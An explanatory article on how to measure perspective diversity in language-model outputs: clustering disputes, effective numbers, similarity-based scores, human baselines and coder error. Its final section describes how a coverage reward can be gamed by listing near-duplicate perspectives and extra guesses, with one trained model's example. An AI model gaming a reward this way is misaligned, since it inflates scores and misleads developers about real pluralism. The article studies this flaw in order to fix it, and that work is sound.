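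In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 models. Jiang and colleagues supplied the metaphors from their original data, though they were not the exact set used for the map. Three clustering methods produced very different results.

| Method | Clusters |
|---|---|
| A mixture model, which fits groups statistically and penalises extra ones | 42 |
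| HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions | 5 |
| Spectral clustering, which links each response to its nearest neighbours and looks for weakly connected groups | 4 |

A two-dimensional map can hide much of this structure. For these responses, it captured only about 18% of the variation in the embeddings.

However, the reanalysis also found three settings that gave exactly two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues describe them as deliberately coarse, but this is true of only two. The third used a smaller minimum cluster size than their main HDBSCAN analysis (10 responses instead of 15), and it used the original study's embedding model instead of one from Google. So a count of two can result from the choice of embedding as well as from a coarse setting.

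The number of clusters also depends on the number of responses. In samples of 750 of the 2,150 metaphors, the mixture model found 16 to 18 clusters, HDBSCAN found two or three, and spectral clustering found one to three. The count of two therefore changes with the method and sample size, but these results don't establish a better count.

#### Counting metaphors instead of clusters

Labels give stronger evidence against the original description. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read each response and record what it compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of responses compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving. There was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and weaving was third.

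The pattern was similar in a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some responses contained several metaphors.

Such responses have a large effect on the *effective number* of metaphors, which is the number of equally common metaphors that would be just as diverse. It is 6.23 for the new sample, but counting only the 617 responses with a single metaphor lowers it to 1.86. A river accounts for 85.1% of these 617 responses and the next most common metaphor for 5.2%, so a value near two doesn't mean there were two main metaphors.

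A single model can have a similar effect. Removing one model's 50 responses, which were long brainstorming lists, lowers the effective number for the original data from 7.11 to 2.05.

The appropriate figure depends on what the score is for. An evaluator of Overton pluralism should keep the lists of metaphors, because each list gives a user several options in one response, as Overton pluralism requires. But only five of the 15 models in the new sample wrote such lists, so 6.23 is a poor guide to the range of answers that a user of one of the other ten models would see.

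Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also depend on how finely metaphors are divided. They kept "ocean" and "tide" separate from "river", although an evaluator could reasonably merge all three. Merging them would raise the river's share of single-metaphor responses only from 85.1% to 85.9%. Splitting "river" could change the results much more. Claude identified 49 different points about time that responses in the new sample made by comparing it to a river. If what a response says about time matters as much as the image it uses, "time is a river" covers many perspectives.

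A language model produced all the labels except for 15 examples that the researchers labelled by hand. In a check on 100 responses from each sample, a separate run of Claude matched the existing labels on whether a river was present for all 100 responses from the new sample and 98 of the 100 from the original data. This check measures consistency rather than accuracy, but it is usually easy to see whether a metaphor mentions a river. The river's dominance among the images is therefore a secure finding, although the total number of metaphors remains uncertain.

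#### How much of the similarity remains?

The dispute is also about what counts as unusually similar. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between responses to *different* requests, typically about 0.11, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two relevant answers to the same request will be much more similar than that because they share a topic and format. They therefore measured the similarity between responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, using both clusters and labels to distinguish the ideas.

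These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Pairs of responses therefore exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of different ideas would, but much of the similarity the original study measured comes from answering the same request.

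This conclusion barely depends on how finely perspectives are split. When HDBSCAN gave unusable results for a request, the researchers had to set the number of clusters themselves. Raising that number from three to eight changed the median similarity across all requests only from 0.715 to 0.728.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study compares the models' metaphors with a matching set from people, so it is unclear whether the models use this one more often than people would. Yang and colleagues' study did compare models with people and found that the models covered less, but it used different tasks and older models.

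The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is worded more cautiously than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. A caption now refers to two "visually prominent regions" on the map instead of "just two primary clusters". The paper also states that the responses to different requests are not a matched baseline, and it describes changes to training as one part of the solution rather than as the necessary one. With these revisions, Jiang and colleagues accept much of the criticism but keep their finding that models often repeat themselves and each other. They do not appear to have published a separate reply.

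#### More varied wording or more ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt could make responses more varied. They asked the 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. They measured the results in two ways.

| Measure | Plain request | Poet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions in which the embeddings spread (participation ratio) | 13.8 | 44.8 |
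| Effective number of ideas, according to a language model's labels | 3.34 | 3.99 |

Diversity more than tripled by the embedding measure, but the number of ideas rose only slightly, and that increase was not statistically significant. The labels may miss some new ideas, because an idea had to appear in at least ten of 100 responses to count. The share of responses that didn't fit any such idea rose from 20% to about 40%, and those responses could be rare ideas or variations that were hard to classify.

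Two embedding measures can rank the same topic in opposite ways. Of the 12 topics, one model's responses about "time" were the least diverse by average similarity and the most diverse by the number of directions in which they spread. The responses were close together, but the small differences between them went in many directions.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which presents a technique for making AI output less uniform, warns that its embedding measures cannot distinguish different wording from different ideas. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new prompt adds perspectives therefore also has to count ideas, using the same rules for splitting and merging them under the old and new prompts.

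## Can a score be reported without fixing one level of detail?

Researchers can make a score depend less on how finely an evaluator divides perspectives. They can give small groups less weight, replace groups with degrees of similarity, report results at several levels of detail, or compare models with people at the same level. Each method helps with part of the problem, but researchers still have to decide which differences matter.

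### Effective numbers

Evaluators usually calculate the *effective number* of equally common perspectives as the exponential of Shannon entropy, *H*. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people or responses with perspective *i*, then

$$D = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It belongs to a family called *Hill numbers*, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

$${}^{q}D = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

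Raising the setting *q* gives rare perspectives less weight. As *Spread* (2012) explains, *q* = 0 gives the plain number of groups, and *q* = 2 gives the Simpson index, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but its value approaches *e<sup>H</sup>* as *q* approaches 1. As *q* approaches infinity, the value approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

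The results below use the residents' shares from the car example (20%, 5%, 10%, 5%, 25%, 5%, 10% and 20% for S1 to S8).

| Level | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 | *q* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 3 | 2.87 | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Theme | 5 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.00 |
| Reason | 8 | 6.69 | 5.88 | 4.00 |

Effective numbers give little weight to tiny, doubtful groups. On OvertonBench's question about carbon emissions, adding a group of one to groups of 49, 8 and 3 people raises the plain count from 3 to 4, but the effective number at *q* = 1 only from 1.79 to 1.93. However, a genuine minority view also counts for little. Effective numbers also measure only variety, so a model could raise them by inventing positions that nobody holds.

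Splitting a group can never lower the effective number. Suppose a group with share *p* splits into parts, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the fraction of the group in part *j*. The group's contribution to the entropy changes from −*p* ln *p* to

$$-\sum_j p\,r_j \ln(p\,r_j) = -p\ln p + p\left(-\sum_j r_j \ln r_j\right)$$

The added term is *p* times the entropy of the split, which is never negative. Adding up all the groups gives the *chain rule*, where *H<sub>i</sub>* is the entropy within group *i*:

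$$H_{\text{fine}} = H_{\text{coarse}} + \sum_i p_i H_i$$

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves chain rules for all Hill numbers, using the example of species spread across islands. For effective numbers at *q* = 1, the sum becomes a product:

$$D_{\text{fine}} = D_{\text{coarse}} \times \prod_i D_i^{\,p_i}$$

In the car example, each side of the debate has a 40% share and splits into two themes with an effective number of 1.94. The result is 2.87 × 1.94<sup>0.4</sup> × 1.94<sup>0.4</sup> = 4.88, as in the table.

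The chain rule also shows that splitting a large group can raise the score more than splitting a small one. Dividing a group with a 5% share in two raises the effective number by at most 3.5%, but dividing a group with a 40% share can raise it by 32%. An evaluator who oversplits the most popular view will therefore still get a badly inflated score.

### Degrees of similarity

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists conditions that ecologists want a diversity measure to meet. One is that merging two identical species should not change the result. Hill numbers treat all groups as completely different, so they fail this test if an evaluator lists one perspective twice in different words. Similarity-based measures are meant to solve this by using a degree of similarity for each pair of items, usually from 0 to 1.

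*Rao's quadratic entropy* is the average difference between two items drawn at random. If *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the difference between items *i* and *j*, then

$$Q = \sum_i\sum_j d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

*Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) describes the *Leinster-Cobbold* family as a way to combine Rao's idea with Hill numbers. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between items *i* and *j*, the formula is

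$${}^{q}D^{Z} = \left(\sum_i p_i \Big(\sum_j z_{ij}\,p_j\Big)^{q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The Leinster-Cobbold number equals the ordinary Hill number if different items have no similarity at all, and any similarity between them lowers it below the Hill number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the formula to places in AI outputs, wrongly states that the Hill number is always the smaller of the two.

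The *Vendi Score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, starts from a table *K* of the similarities between *n* items. It uses the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, written *λ<sub>i</sub>*, which show how much of the collection lies along each independent direction:

$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

It is *n* if the items have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. The table shows the three measures for S1 (cleaner air), S2 (lower emissions) and S5 (shops lose customers), with equal shares. S5 has a similarity of 0 to the other two, and difference is 1 minus similarity.

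| Similarity of S1 and S2 | Rao | Leinster-Cobbold (*q* = 1) | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.29 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

None of the measures requires a yes-or-no decision about whether S1 and S2 are the same perspective. But the score still varies from 1.89 to 3 depending on how similar the evaluator thinks they are, so the evaluator still chooses a level of detail when setting the similarity function.

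*Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) uses a common function to convert a distance *d* into a similarity of *e*<sup>−*ud*</sup>, where the scaling factor *u* sets the level of detail. At *u* = 0, all items count as identical and the effective number is 1. As *u* grows, even close variants become separate items.

An evaluator can also base similarity on a hierarchy, an approach that *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (2022) analyses for species. For the car statements, let the similarity be *a* for two reasons within one theme, *b* for two themes within one stance, and 0 for different stances. At *q* = 2, the residents' shares give

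$$D = \frac{1}{0.17 + 0.04a + 0.15b}$$

Setting *a* and *b* to 0 gives the count by reason (5.88), setting only *a* to 1 gives the count by theme (4.76), and setting both to 1 gives the count by stance (2.78). Setting *a* to 0.8 and *b* to 0.4 gives 3.82, a compromise between the levels. The main advantage is that readers can see the chosen values and object to them.

Embedding similarities are much harder to inspect. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, contradictory answers had an average similarity of 0.91. Two answers with that similarity have a Vendi Score of 1.20, so one answer for and one against would together count as little more than one view.

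*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and on sentences from Wikipedia. Each test changed the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how different the topics were, while holding the other two fixed. No measure responded to only one of these changes, so a higher score doesn't show which one occurred. The results also depended on the embedding model. The average distance between pairs, a popular measure, was weak at detecting when sentences were spread unevenly across topics with one model and strong with another. Opposing opinions on a single topic would probably be harder to tell apart than the topics in these tests.

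### Do sixteen models amount to fewer than two voices?

In August 2026, Vega-Barbas and colleagues used the Vendi Score to measure how many distinct readings a panel of language models provides. Sixteen models from ten families interpreted 15 invented psychotherapy cases, 30 times each. Each time, the model wrote 600 to 800 words in Spanish and chose one or more of ten therapeutic frameworks. The temperature was 0.4, and reasoning was off where possible.

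After removing failed outputs, the researchers compared the remaining 7,082 texts using one embedding model. The sixteen models produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct readings per case on average, compared with 1.43 for sixteen texts by a single model. The single-model figure is slightly too high because those texts came from prompts that listed the frameworks in different orders, so using sixteen models may add more than 0.26 readings per case.

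The comparison with one model is useful, but the figure of 1.69 depends heavily on the similarity scale. Two readings of the same case had an average similarity of about 0.904, and sixteen texts with exactly that similarity to each other would score about 1.73. Some of the similarity must come from discussing the same patient in the same format. If an evaluator attributed a similarity of 0.8 to the shared patient and format alone, and rescaled the numbers so that 0.8 became 0, the same sixteen texts would score about 6.7. Both the 0.8 baseline and the embedding model's original scale are arbitrary choices.

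The score may also miss differences that therapists would care about. It averaged 1.70 in the quarter of runs where the models agreed least on a framework, compared with 1.64 where they agreed most. Vega-Barbas and colleagues conclude that the shared list of frameworks does not explain the similarity. The embeddings may instead barely register the difference between, for example, a reading based on attachment and one based on family systems. Cases written to allow several readings scored no higher than the others, though nobody had independently checked that they were more open. The study had no readings by human therapists for comparison.

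Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about what makes outputs more diverse. In *More Is Not More* (July 2026), Yao gave seven models 100 open-ended questions from real users. A language model extracted individual opinions from the answers, and Yao measured the average distance between their embeddings and counted the clusters at a similarity threshold of 0.65. The table shows how much each measure rose when the models played detailed characters instead of answering as themselves.

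| Set-up | Average distance | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | +13.6% | +46% |
| Three-turn conversations | +11.5% | +82% |
| Group discussions | +11.9% | +15% |

The characters helped about equally in every set-up when measured by average distance, but far more in conversations than in discussions when measured by number of clusters. Both results can hold because an opinion close to existing ones can form a new cluster while hardly changing the average distance. A reader who saw only one measure would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

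Yao counted clusters using equal numbers of opinions, drawing 30 random samples and averaging the results. Equal numbers matter because the models gave an average of 338 opinions per question in separate answers without a character, but only 204 with the most detailed characters.

### Reporting a curve

An evaluator can score each model at every level of a hierarchy, or at a range of similarity thresholds, and publish the resulting curves. If one model's curve is above another's throughout, the models' ranking does not depend on the level of detail within that range. If the curves cross, the evaluator should report where.

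Averaging each curve into a single number brings back the original problem, because the average depends on which levels the evaluator includes and how often each is counted. In the car example, Model A has the higher average over the three levels of stance, theme and reason (0.66 against 0.63), but Model B has the higher average over all 15 nested groupings of the statements (0.64 against 0.57).

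Human judgements can at least narrow the range of thresholds. Fu and colleagues tested how accurately their similarity model matched paraphrases to the original perspectives at thresholds from 0.65 to 0.80. Accuracy peaked at 94.4% at 0.70 and stayed within one percentage point of that from 0.68 to 0.71. Plotting the score across this narrower range would show whether the choice of threshold affects the ranking. But paraphrases test only whether the model recognises rewordings, so they can't show whether S1 and S2 should count separately.

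### Comparing models with the same number of people

A coverage score is easier to interpret next to the score of an equal-sized human sample on the same list. If each of *n* people gives one perspective, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share who hold perspective *i*, their expected coverage is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose the scores of Models A and B each came from five pooled responses. The table compares them with five randomly chosen residents.

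| Level | Five residents | Model A ÷ residents | Model B ÷ residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Reason | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.39 |

People's coverage also falls as the list becomes finer, so a model's low score on a long list doesn't necessarily mean poor pluralism. The samples from people and the model must be the same size, because 20 residents would be expected to cover 0.83 of the reasons, almost twice as much as five residents would.

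Dividing by the human score can't show which model is better, because it divides both models' scores by the same number at each level of detail. A fair comparison with people is also difficult, since a model may write 400 words in each response while a resident writes one sentence. Still, comparing models with people can support findings that hold across levels of detail. For example, Yang and colleagues found that their models covered less than people on average at every radius they tried.

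### Including coders' uncertainty

Agreement statistics usually appear separately from the scores they affect. A better approach is to recompute each model's coverage using each coder's labels and report how far it moves. If a language model did most of the coding, people can label a random sample and use it to correct the full result:

$$\text{Corrected coverage} = \text{machine coverage} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{machine label)}$$

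A label is 1 if the response expresses the perspective and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is over the sample.

Suppose a machine coder checks 2,000 pairs of responses and perspectives for each of two models, C and D. Two people then independently check the same random 200 pairs for each model.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Machine coverage | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Correction from Coder 1 | −24/200 = −0.12 | −6/200 = −0.03 |
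| Corrected coverage, Coder 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Correction from Coder 2 | −16/200 = −0.08 | −4/200 = −0.02 |
| Corrected coverage, Coder 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The machine coder scored Model C too high, and both people's corrections put Model D ahead, but the sample is small. If Coder 1 found 28 false matches and 4 missed ones for Model C, and 14 false matches and 8 missed ones for Model D, the lead of 0.05 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. The margin would be wider if errors clustered on the same questions. The evaluator should therefore report that the two models are too close to rank.

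Researchers can calculate the score with several codebooks, but they should keep differences between codebooks separate from disagreements between coders. When two coders disagree about whether a response mentions disabled people, more evidence or a clearer rule may show who is right. But a codebook that counts stances and one that counts reasons may both be right. Leading in nine of 15 groupings does not mean Model B has a 60% chance of being more pluralistic.

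### What happens when coverage becomes a training reward?

A flaw in a score matters more when developers train a model to maximise that score, as Fu and colleagues did. Their method generates several responses to the same prompt, scores them with a three-part reward, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above average.

| Part | What earns it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
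| Coverage | Matching more of the reference perspectives | 1.5 |
| Uniqueness | Having fewer near-duplicates among the listed perspectives | 0.3 |
| Format | Following the required layout, with a deduction of 0.2 for repetitive lines | 0.2 |

To detect duplicates, the program merges listed perspectives whose embedding similarity exceeds a threshold. It then divides the number of remaining groups by the number of perspectives listed. To measure coverage, it matches listed perspectives one-to-one with reference perspectives, so two rewordings cannot both count toward the same reference perspective.

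Oversplitting can still increase the reward if the *reference list* contains near-duplicates. Suppose a response lists five distinct perspectives and matches two of five references. Coverage is 0.4, which earns 0.9. The model then adds a close variant of one of its perspectives, and the variant matches a near-duplicate in the reference list. Coverage rises to 0.6, which earns 1.2. If the program detects the duplicate, uniqueness falls to 5/6 and the uniqueness reward drops from 0.3 to 0.2, so the response still gains 0.2 overall. The gain disappears only if the deduction for repetitive lines also applies.

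After the researchers cleaned the data, 9.2% of situations still had redundant perspectives by their own measure. In one sample response, about stealing from a corrupt government, the trained model listed 13 perspectives, including both "Rule of law" and "Duty to uphold the law".

The reward also does not penalize perspectives that match nothing in the reference list, so a model can add distinct guesses to increase its chance of a match without lowering its reward.

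Increasing the weight of the uniqueness reward to match that of coverage raised the uniqueness score on questions with five reference perspectives from 97.7 to 99.0, but lowered the main test score from 54.6 to 43.7. One likely reason is that the easiest way to avoid repetition is to list fewer perspectives.

The main test used reference lists from the same dataset as the training, so it would reward the same kinds of oversplitting. Results on OvertonBench are more independent because its groups come from people's votes. There, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.428 after training, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model when asked for multiple perspectives. This is some evidence that the model learned to cover more views. But Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the ratings, and Fu and colleagues changed its instructions to ask whether a response contained *at least one* perspective that matched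 the person's view, which gives long lists an advantage.

A more direct test would be to merge the near-duplicates in the reference lists and score the trained and untrained models again. If the model had learned to cover more views, most of its improvement should remain.
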